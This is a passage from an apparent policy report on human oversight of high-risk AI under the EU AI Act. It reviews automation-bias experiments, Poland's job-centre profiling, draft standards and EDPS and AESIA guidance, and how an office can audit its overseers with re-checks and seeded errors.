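The published counts also show how often the clinicians caught the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of the readings. When shown the wrong diagnosis, the clinicians were right in 67% of those readings, compared with 77% when they read the same scans alone. The wrong suggestions therefore lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points, which is a serious drop, but the clinicians were far from following the AI blindly. Across all readings, the clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than the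 clinicians alone or the AI alone, which was right about 91% of the time. This meets the standard for "synergy", the most demanding form of oversight in the framework by Gaube and colleagues.

The clinicians with the least relevant training gained the most and were also the easiest to mislead. Those without sports medicine training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%. On average, the AI corrected each of them 36 times and misled them 4.5 times, while it corrected each sports medicine expert, a group that started at 96.5%, 4.4 times and misled them 1.6 times. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

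Radiologists did much worse at catching errors in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

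The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why the knee clinicians did so much better. One plausible reason is that the radiologists had to choose a category on a graded scale, where it is easy to justify choosing the neighbouring one. They also received a run of correct advice before the first error.

### Lenders and recruiters who ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the uses in Annex III. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and also received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other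 characteristics, and the "fair" ones left both out.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants, 12 times. Some had the generic AI, some had the fair AI and some had no AI. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked did more sums or repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

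The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, so the warning about discrimination did not make them noticeably more sceptical of the generic AI than of the fair one.

Even this slight influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. The generic AI, which favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and against Italians. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

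The Commission's summaries of these results sound quite different from each other. In March 2024, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its January 2025 announcement, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says they are "just as likely to follow advice" whether or not an AI is programmed for fairness. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the second could easily think that overseers tend to obey the AI. The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attributes the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias, which is the only one of the two that Article 14 mentions.

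The finding that oversight "does not prevent discrimination" comes from comparing people who had the generic AI with people who had no AI. Compared with letting the generic AI make the choices itself, human oversight presumably did reduce discrimination, because the overseers ignored so many of its recommendations. But they did so by disregarding the AI in general rather than by spotting its bias.

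They paid for this in performance. The table compares average results from both experiments.

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, correct diagnoses | 87.2% | about 91% | 96.4% |
| Lending with generic AI, tokens repaid | 109.1 | 119.8 | 109.8 |
| Lending with fair AI, tokens repaid | 109.1 | 114.9 | 107.2 |
| Hiring with generic AI, sums done | 59.1 | 64.8 | 59.9 |
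| Hiring with fair AI, sums done | 59.1 | 61.2 | 59.9 |

The AI's lead in lending and hiring may be somewhat inflated because the researchers had no separate data to test their models on. They warn that this could overstate how well the models generalise.

The AI outperformed the average person in every row, but only the knee clinicians did better with its help than either they or the AI did alone. They were already skilled at the task, whereas the lenders and recruiters chose no better than chance when they worked alone. The researchers also deliberately gave the lenders and recruiters only the information that the AI had. Someone with no skill at a task and no extra information can't know which recommendations to reject, however conscientious they are.

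### Explanations, warnings and other remedies

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023), a randomised survey of US hospital clinicians, found that systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate. The usual image explanations, which are meant to show what the AI looked at, did not offset the harm, although software companies often offer explanations as the remedy.

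Later work has made this result more specific. *Trusting the Tool* cites some studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. For a housing benefit claim, an explanation such as "income above the limit, see the payslip on page 4" is easy to check. A list of 20 weighted factors is hardly easier to check than the whole file, but it may reassure the reviewer because it looks thorough.

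An explanation can also address a specific fault, such as unfairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made simulated parole decisions fairer. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is a weak measure on its own because people should agree with good advice.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. Wang and colleagues warned clinicians about low-confidence diagnoses and marked them with a colour, yet the AI misled the clinicians most often on those diagnoses. But *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study in which warning people about the risk of AI error made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Knowing that the system can fail may help overseers without showing them which cases it gets wrong.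 If so, making overseers aware of automation bias, which Article 14 requires providers to enable, is worthwhile but won't be enough.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI-assisted social science by placing human checkpoints before the researcher sees the results that depend on them. It reports that this workflow can materially reduce failures. It did not measure how long reviewers spent at each checkpoint or what they looked at, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from their attention.

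The drawback is that a caseworker who has to assess every claim before seeing the software's recommendation saves little time, and offices usually buy the software to save time.

People also correct fewer AI errors when correcting them takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output. Requiring a written justification to override the AI but only one click to accept its output therefore seems likely to discourage some good overrides, even if the office only wanted to prevent careless ones.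 This is about as close as the experiments come to testing workload, and there is much less evidence from them about how the same person performs on the 200th file of the day.

The effect of training is harder to judge. All the knee clinicians had a briefing with examples of AI errors, so the experiment can't show what the briefing achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. It would be sensible to show trainees some of the software's mistakes in their first week, before they learn to trust it.

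Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of hiding the diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans, 8% of the total. Misleading cases would fall from 132 to 77, a 41.7% reduction in automation bias, while helpful corrections would fall only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would fall by only 8.6%, from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated these figures from the existing readings and did not rerun the experiment.

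Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) take up the idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using additional models to decide which predictions to withhold from clinicians, partly because predictions can be less accurate for some groups of patients. They conclude that this can improve joint performance. This is a significant change of approach because it no longer relies on the overseer to resist bad advice. But someone has to know in advance where the advice is bad, and a new kind of error would get through.

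### The Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data, some of which clerks collected in an interview. It was originally meant to be advisory, and clerks could refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* reports that early statistics indicated clerks refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases.

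AlgorithmWatch explains that the clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

A low override rate does not prove that oversight failed, because the software may have made few errors. If it had put 1% of people in the wrong profile, clerks who overrode 1% of its results could have caught every error. If it had put 20% in the wrong profile, the same clerks could have caught at most one error in 20. The share of errors that overseers catch by overriding results can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, so the override rate is of little use for judging oversight unless the error rate is known.

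Nobody seems to have measured how many Polish profiles were wrong, but there is good evidence that the software was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the software failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than the results of analysis. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless for their daily work, and 80% said it should change.

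The 1% looks bad in light of this evidence. Many clerks worked in offices that had a low opinion of the software, yet they almost never overruled it.

However, the figure may understate the clerks' influence. In the interview, clerks asked an open question about the main obstacle to finding work and had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could perhaps choose a different option without an override appearing in the statistics. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied by local office. In many places the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while elsewhere it was one part of a broader assessment, and in some cases staff adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

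The case also illustrates Green's point about accountability. Officially, a clerk had the final say, but the law that introduced the profiling gave unemployed people no way to find out how the software assessed them, challenge the result or demand human intervention. The government agreed to scrap the system only after Poland's constitutional court ruled against it in 2018, holding that the law itself should have specified what data the system used.

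### When overseers do help

The knee experiment is a counterexample to the claim that people can't oversee AI. Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The experiments give some idea of what it takes to meet these conditions.

Overseers need to be good at the task without the AI. Experience helped in both the knee and mammogram studies, but even experienced readers missed some of the AI's errors. This is a problem for an office that buys software because it can't recruit enough experienced staff.

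Human overseers also need information that the AI did not use, or at least a tendency to make different mistakes. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said that they could judge individual circumstances and "soft" qualities better than an AI. They may have been flattering themselves, and the experiment gave them no chance to demonstrate this ability. But HIIG, in a case study of credit lending, also concludes that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A caseworker who can phone a claimant to ask about a strange bank transfer can get information that the AI's score does not contain.

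Finally, overseers need enough time in the working day to check and override the system, and it must be safe for them to do so. The Polish clerks were able to override the system and had reasons to, but they lacked the time and security to do it.

### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory tasks differ from office work in ways that could make overseers look better or worse. Errors are far more common in experiments. In the mammography study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. A caseworker whose software makes one mistake in 100 files has much less reason to stay alert, so laboratory results could well overstate how many rare errors people would catch.

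Experiments also remove information and consequences. The knee clinicians could not examine a patient, and they checked 200 scans in a row for only one type of injury. The lenders and recruiters were real professionals, but they were predicting how well strangers would do sums or how much of a small loan they would return. In the interviews they said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and an anonymous online test can hardly reproduce that pressure. People might try harder with a real claimant in front of them, though perhaps not if a manager were counting the files they completed.

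Most experiments are also too short to show how habits develop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their old practice, a change that an experiment lasting a few weeks would have missed.

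## What must providers and deployers put in place?

No single organisation can supply the skill, information, time and job security that overseers need. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the AI Act as making the provider responsible for design and the deployer for the organisational side. In the housing benefit office, the software company determines what the caseworker can see and click. The office then decides who does the job and how many files they get.

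The closest thing to an official plan for providers is a draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, which is neither final nor binding. The British standards body's page on it, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN charges at least €105.20 for the text, but the table of contents is free, and its headings suggest a sensible order of work.

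### Risk scenarios and reaction time

DIN's table of contents begins with the identification of risk scenarios, followed by the reaction timeframe and then the selection of oversight measures. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, also treats oversight as a risk control that providers must implement and verify within their risk management.

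In one scenario for the benefits software, an illegible payslip leads to a wrongful refusal. The reaction time is the period in which somebody could still prevent the harm. If the software finishes its last batch at 5 p.m. and the letters go out at 6 p.m., a caseworker with 40 proposed refusals has 90 seconds for each. A provider that starts with the override button may never notice this problem. If it calculates the time per case before selling the software, it can make the software hold every refusal until someone releases it.

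The draft has one heading for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and another for overload and conflict. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are an obvious example of the first. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over them. An agent that can send fifty letters a minute needs a limit on how many it may send, because a person could not read them fast enough to intervene.

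The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, makes a similar point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Operators need to know a system's limits, and the system also needs safeguards that keep it within them. VDE goes further and presents built-in constraints as a duty of providers, although Recital 73 calls for them only "where appropriate".

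### Three ways to involve a person

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Each has a characteristic weakness.

Retrospective review is the cheapest option, particularly if staff check only a sample. The EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by then, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends sampling across different groups and checking more of the risky or low-confidence cases. Retrospective review could be adequate for a payment that is a few euros too low, which the benefits office can correct next month, but it's a poor way to catch a refusal that causes a family to lose its home.

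Alerts reduce how much operators have to monitor, but they work only if the system recognises that something is wrong. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will do this among the common false assumptions about automated decisions, because many have no mechanism for handing over unusual cases. Its example of a good design is a welfare system that alerts an operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when there is undocumented hardship. Any provider could program the first alert as a simple rule, but the second is much harder because undocumented hardship is unlikely to be in the data. The EDPS also describes Babylon Health's symptom checker, which sometimes failed to detect heart attacks and so could hardly have alerted a doctor to them.

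Continuous monitoring is awkward because it relies on human attention. According to the EDPS, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The operator can't verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A provider can combine the three. The benefits software might hold all refusals for a caseworker, raise an alert when documents conflict, and send a sample of approvals to a reviewer each week.

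Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), is stricter. Its non-binding guide to Article 14, which grew out of a Spanish pilot programme for testing AI systems under supervision, usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems. It advises against a human on the loop because the harm may be hard to reverse. AESIA defines "on the loop" as intervention after the event, so its objection is mainly to late intervention. Baum and Laux think good on-the-loop oversight can protect people better than a formal approval step, but their definition includes stopping a decision before it takes effect, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

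AESIA recommends that a person validate every action, even where the volume is high, but it sets no minimum time for each validation. An office could follow this recommendation and still have one caseworker approve 240 files a day.

### Interpreting an output, rejecting it and stopping the system

The draft standard's next headings cover automation bias, support for interpreting outputs and training material for "designated persons", its term for overseers. AESIA recommends adapting the information to the reader. In its example of a system for granting aid to families, officials see how accurate the system's predictions are and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians get the same information in technical terms, and families learn why the system proposed a refusal and what would have to change for them to qualify.

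Simple explanations can make decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and they made significantly worse choices when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Where overseers have no natural way to check a result, as with a credit score, the EDPS notes that many scholars prefer models built so that people can follow them, such as a short set of rules or a decision tree. A provider has to choose the type of model at the beginning, because redesigning the screen later cannot make up for a model that people cannot follow.

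The draft then has separate headings for the functions "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition". Article 14(4) uses the first three words without defining them, and in a benefits office they would plausibly mean different things. A caseworker disregards a recommended refusal by deciding the claim as if there were no recommendation, and overrides it by approving the claim instead. To reverse a refusal that has already gone out, the software must also identify and undo its effects, such as a stopped payment or a notice to the landlord.

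Stopping a system safely also takes planning. AESIA wants a way to deactivate every system immediately and a continuity plan for the process it supports. If nobody can handle claims by hand when the benefits software stops, families go unpaid, so staff will hesitate to stop it. In a safe state, existing payments might continue while no refusals go out.

For remote biometric identification, the draft has one heading on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and another on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. Building the two-person check into the software is more reliable than telling staff to remember it.

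### What overseers wanted from the screen

Providers usually design these functions without asking the people who will use them. By contrast, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) consulted potential users in workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The 12 participants had experience of grading, and half came from computer science and half from psychology. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, they designed their ideal interface on paper.

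Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results, and later called this inefficient. Some were bored or felt useless. One said they fell back into old grading habits because of how the answers were laid out, although they knew they were supposed to oversee the AI.

The researchers identified four needs. Participants wanted their role and responsibilities to be clear, and several groups changed the interface to achieve this. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject decision for individual tests, leaving only a button to finish the whole task. Participants also wanted to know where the AI was strong or weak, for example through confidence scores and highlights on the passages on which a grade was based.

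The third need was to contribute something meaningful. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away, while another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience. A benefits screen that listed refusals close to the income limit first could therefore help claimants and motivate the caseworker, although it would draw attention away from other errors.

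Finally, the participants wanted contact with other people. One group designed a "Board of Shame" where tutors could share odd answers with each other. Others wanted to talk to the AI as a colleague, and one group gave it the form of a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features may increase bias and over-reliance.

The workshops had only twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, and did not measure whether the new designs would help anyone catch more errors. Some of the designs would also be legally risky in a benefits office. Article 22 GDPR applies to each decision, so the office can't simply remove individual decisions from the screen. Another design lets overseers correct a grade only by asking the AI to reconsider, which makes their role clearer but leaves them no way to override the AI if it repeats its answer. The workshops are more convincing about the underlying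 problem, that experts asked to oversee an AI will tend to redo its work unless the interface gives them a better way to spend their time.

### What the provider may leave to the deployer

The provider can also leave some measures to the deployer. The draft has headings on the conditions for doing so and on limits to the remaining risk. Without such limits, a provider could respond to every risk scenario by writing "staff must check this carefully" in the manual.

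*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests checking this handover by asking whether the deployer's measures are feasible, whether the provider has explained how to implement them, and whether the two organisations keep exchanging information as new risks emerge. This exchange is easy to neglect, but it matters because caseworkers will probably find weaknesses that the provider never tested for. Even a good manual guarantees little on its own, since the Act imposes only minimal obligations on deployers to implement the provider's measures, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out.

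### People, time and authority

The most practical guide for deployers is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* from May 2026. It is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. It is meant for EU institutions, but a town could use most of it.

**Selection and training.** The checklist calls for an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires. New staff should practise on known failures of the system and learn about automation bias, and top managers should be trained too. The EDPS's 2025 report adds that operators should know which kind of mistake to watch for most closely, and need criteria for cases with no single right answer. When the provider updates the software, the office has to review its oversight procedure, because the caseworkers may have learned to watch for errors the new version no longer makes.

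**Time.** Overseers should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while they review. The checklist doesn't suggest a number, but an office can work one out. Suppose 70% of claims are renewals that take two minutes to check, 30% are difficult claims that take 20 minutes, and a caseworker can review files for six hours a day. The average is 7.4 minutes per file, so the limit would be 48 files a day. The office would need five caseworkers to handle the 240 files it now gives to one, which could easily wipe out the savings it expected from the software.

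The EDPS also wants more than one person to independently review each decision with legal effects. Every housing benefit decision has legal effects, so if an office did this without hiring more staff, each reviewer would have half as long per file. It would make more sense to use a second reviewer only for refusals and cuts. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict, because they could then defer to that as well as to the system's recommendation.

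**Authority.** The job description should state that overseers may override the system. The checklist also includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the entire system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. Managers and performance targets can easily undermine these formal powers. In the Polish job centres, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed the notices without proper review. An office that wants overseers to use their authority also has to change such targets.

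**Escalation.** Overseers will sometimes disagree with each other or with a system's high-confidence output. The checklist recommends a documented tie-breaker for both situations and, where necessary, a decision by senior management. But if caseworkers have to refer every disagreement with a high-confidence score to their managers, they no longer have the power to override it. A better rule would let the caseworker's decision stand unless a manager gives written reasons for changing it, and would put any refusal on hold in the meantime.

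**Records.** AESIA wants the system to log what it proposed and what the person finally did. The checklist adds that someone should analyse all overrides. An office should examine a share of the acceptances just as closely, because if it reviews only overrides, staff can avoid scrutiny by accepting what the system proposes.

These arrangements can also affect whether a decision counts as "solely" automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes a recent Austrian judgment in which several controls counted against such a finding. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny, record keeping, discussing the outcome with the person concerned and a right to independent review.

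### An aid office and an insulin pump

AESIA's guide applies its advice to two invented systems, one that proposes how much aid a family should get and another that proposes insulin doses for patients with a chronic disease. Both are labelled "human in the loop", but they need quite different arrangements.

| | Aid-granting system | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates the proposal | A public official | A doctor, before the patient administers the dose |
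| Why AESIA wants validation | The decision has a serious impact and isn't urgent | A wrong dose could harm the patient immediately |
| What the overseer checks | The family's economic and social information | Blood values that the system has collected |
| What the affected person learns | Reasons for the amount or refusal, and what would change it | The doses and their effects, as a doctor would explain them |

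The official can put a difficult claim aside and ask the family for another document. The delay does some harm, since rent is due every month, but a day rarely matters. A patient may not be able to wait a day for insulin, so the pump needs someone on call and a fallback for when the doctor doesn't answer. AESIA's procedures include alerts that either the system or the patient can trigger. Unlike the family, who have no comparable role in running the aid system, the patient is therefore part of the oversight as well as the person at risk, and needs training too.

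In AESIA's version of the pump, a doctor must validate the dose before the patient refills the pump. That is realistic if the dose changes only occasionally. No doctor could approve every dose of a pump that adjusted itself every few minutes, so its provider would have to build in hard limits, and the doctor would set those limits and respond to alerts.

The two overseers also depend on the system to different degrees. The guide introduces the need for oversight with the example of a faulty device that misreads a patient's blood and proposes the wrong dose. It suggests that a doctor check the dose against the patient's blood values, but those values come from the same device. The doctor would question a wildly abnormal reading, but a plausible wrong reading would make the wrong dose look right, so the doctor needs a second measurement. The aid official can usually compare the proposal with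 the family's original documents, provided that the screen shows them and not just the data that the software extracted.

The stop button also has different effects in the two systems. Claims go back to staff when the aid system is switched off, but switching off an insulin pump can endanger a patient who depends on it, so the pump's safe state has to include another way to get the right dose.

### Blame without control

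An office can appoint and train an overseer, give them an override button, and still leave them unable to prevent much. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". As the EDPS recounts, she compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technological system. Ben Wagner described a similar position in a 2019 article, *Liable, but not in control?*, which the EDPS cites for the term "quasi-automation", where a person formally makes the decision but is influenced by the system's recommendation. If they accept the output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process automated in effect.

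Suppose the software in the benefits office skips an illegible payslip and recommends refusal with high confidence. The caseworker, who has two minutes and no sign that a document is missing, clicks "confirm", and the family loses its home. The log contains the caseworker's name, the recommendation and the click, so investigators find human error and order more training. The software and the quota stay the same, and the next illegible payslip leads to another wrongful refusal. Blaming the caseworker is unfair, and it's also bad for safety because the office stops looking for the cause.

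Official guidance can encourage employers to blame the person overseeing a system for its errors. One passage in AESIA's guidance assigns final responsibility to the people responsible for the system in the provider's and user's organisations. Another, on automation bias, assigns it to the people who interact with the system. An employer could quote the second passage against a caseworker who never had a realistic chance to find the error.

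Providers can shift blame too. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system's recommendations. The EDPS's checklist therefore rules out using oversight to compensate for a faulty product. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, nobody should put it into service until the provider has fixed it.

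After a failure, the checklist calls for a root-cause analysis to establish what went wrong and why before anyone asks who was at the screen. For that, the log would need to show what the caseworker could see, how long the file was open and how many other files were waiting, in addition to AESIA's pair of entries. A third button next to "confirm" and "override" would also help, so that the caseworker could return a file as "not reviewed". The manager who set the quota would then have to deal with those files, and couldn't later claim that someone had checked them.

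None of this excuses an overseer who had the means to act and didn't. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's system had not adequately ensured that she was paying attention. A fair inquiry must be able to reach both conclusions, because one that can examine only the driver will leave the next driver working the same long, uneventful shifts.

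## How can an organisation test whether its oversight works?

An organisation can test whether its overseers notice mistakes instead of waiting for an accident to find out. The easiest figures to collect, such as the override rate, are the least informative. The share of errors that overseers catch is harder to measure but closer to the aim of Article 14.

### Two months with the same override rate

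In an invented example, a benefits office gets 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations a month from its software, and 500 of them are wrong. Overseers override 300 recommendations in March and 300 in September. Of these overrides, 180 are right in March and 285 are right in September, after some retraining.

Because the answer is always yes or no, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a right one creates a new error. In March the overseers remove 180 errors and add 120, so 440 remain.

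| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 60% | 95% |
| Share of errors caught | 36% | 57% |
| New errors added | 120 | 15 |
| Errors remaining | 440 | 230 |

A manager who watched only the override rate would see no change, although wrong decisions fell by almost half.

The share of overrides that were correct is a more useful measure. In this example, oversight reduces the number of errors only if that share is above 50%. With 150 correct overrides and 150 wrong ones, the office would end the month with 500 errors, as many as the software made. But an overseer can score perfectly on this measure by overriding only the ten most obvious mistakes and missing the other 490.

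The share of errors caught has the opposite weakness, because someone who overrides everything catches all 500 errors and adds 9,500 new ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how airport security research deals with this, by separating four outcomes according to whether a threat is present and whether the screener reports one. An office needs the same four counts, and it should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately because they differ in severity.

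### Finding the errors that nobody overrode

A real office wouldn't know that 500 recommendations were wrong, but it can have an experienced caseworker decide the 300 overridden files again, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision. That alone would distinguish March from September. In the audit guidance in *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log every override with the reasons for it, which helps with this check. It also expects them to document their sampling method and the error rate they are prepared to tolerate.

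The office can find the missed errors only by checking a random sample of the 9,700 recommendations that the overseers accepted. A sample of 300 from March would contain about ten errors. Because that count is so small, it is consistent with anything from about 180 to 580 missed errors in the whole month, so the overseers may have caught half of all errors or only a quarter.

Appeals are a poor substitute for the re-check, because claimants rarely appeal against a payment that is too high, and many people whom an office wrongly refuses never appeal either. The re-check also has a limit, because a measured error rate of 5% doesn't mean much if two experienced reviewers disagree about one file in ten.

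An organisation may have reason to look more closely at a reviewer who usually agrees with the software. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

### Time per case and capacity

Reviewing 10,000 files a month at two minutes each takes 333 hours. A caseworker who reviews for six hours a day on 20 days has 120 hours, so the office needs three caseworkers. It needs more than ten if each file takes 7.4 minutes, the average for the earlier mix of renewals and difficult claims. An office with a single caseworker has only 43 seconds per file and should expect to fail any further test of its oversight.

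Aviation law limits how long people may do this kind of work without a pause, but the AI Act does not. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, quotes an EU regulation under which staff who screen cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then spend at least ten minutes away from image review. If the benefits office adopted that schedule, its 333 hours of review would be spread over 500 working hours, although caseworkers could do other work during the breaks.

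Recorded time is better evidence of bad oversight than of good oversight. Nobody can read 30 pages in ten seconds, but a file left open for ten minutes may not have been read either. Averages are particularly misleading. If the office spends 20 seconds on each of 9,000 files and 17 minutes on each of the other 1,000, the average is two minutes.

The office should also check which files get the 17 minutes. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate in the same process is rejected with one click because of a low score. The office should compare review times for refusals and approvals, and look at the fastest tenth of refusals rather than the average.

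### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a case with a known wrong output that the office places among real cases to see whether overseers notice the error. The office knows the right answer in advance, so it doesn't have to search for missed errors afterwards. The ICO suggests a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", using deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

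Suppose the office plants 50 wrong recommendations and the overseers catch 18, or 36%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true catch rates consistent with this result, runs from about 24% to 50%. The office can be fairly sure that its overseers miss at least half of such errors, but it can't tell whether they catch 30% or 45%. If it planted 200 cases and the overseers again caught 36%, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 43%.

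The best evidence on this method comes from airports, many of which insert pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 728 screeners' responses to 1.2 million of these inserted images at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per person were enough for a first indication of who was better at finding them, as long as the images were not too easy. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a more reliable measurement, which required 159 to 324 images per person, depending on the period.

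These are large numbers for an office. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the benefits office would plant 290 errors a month, or 29 for each of ten caseworkers, and would need more than three months to get even a first indication of how well an individual caseworker detects them. Seeded errors are therefore much better for judging the office's oversight arrangements than for ranking its staff.

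The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in these tests, so the method measures something relevant to detecting real threats. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, and Buser and colleagues warn against reading a 90% score as a 90% chance of detecting an actual threat.

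One reason may be that planted images often look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. Judging by the ratings, 34% contained visible artefacts or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. In a benefits office, an unusually neat payslip could likewise reveal that a claim was planted, and caseworkers would then learn to recognise the test claims.

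Planted cases also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Adding planted Ts, with immediate feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts that were not planted. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers planted that kind. They conclude that planted cases work by making targets seem more common, and that they work only when they closely resemble the real targets.

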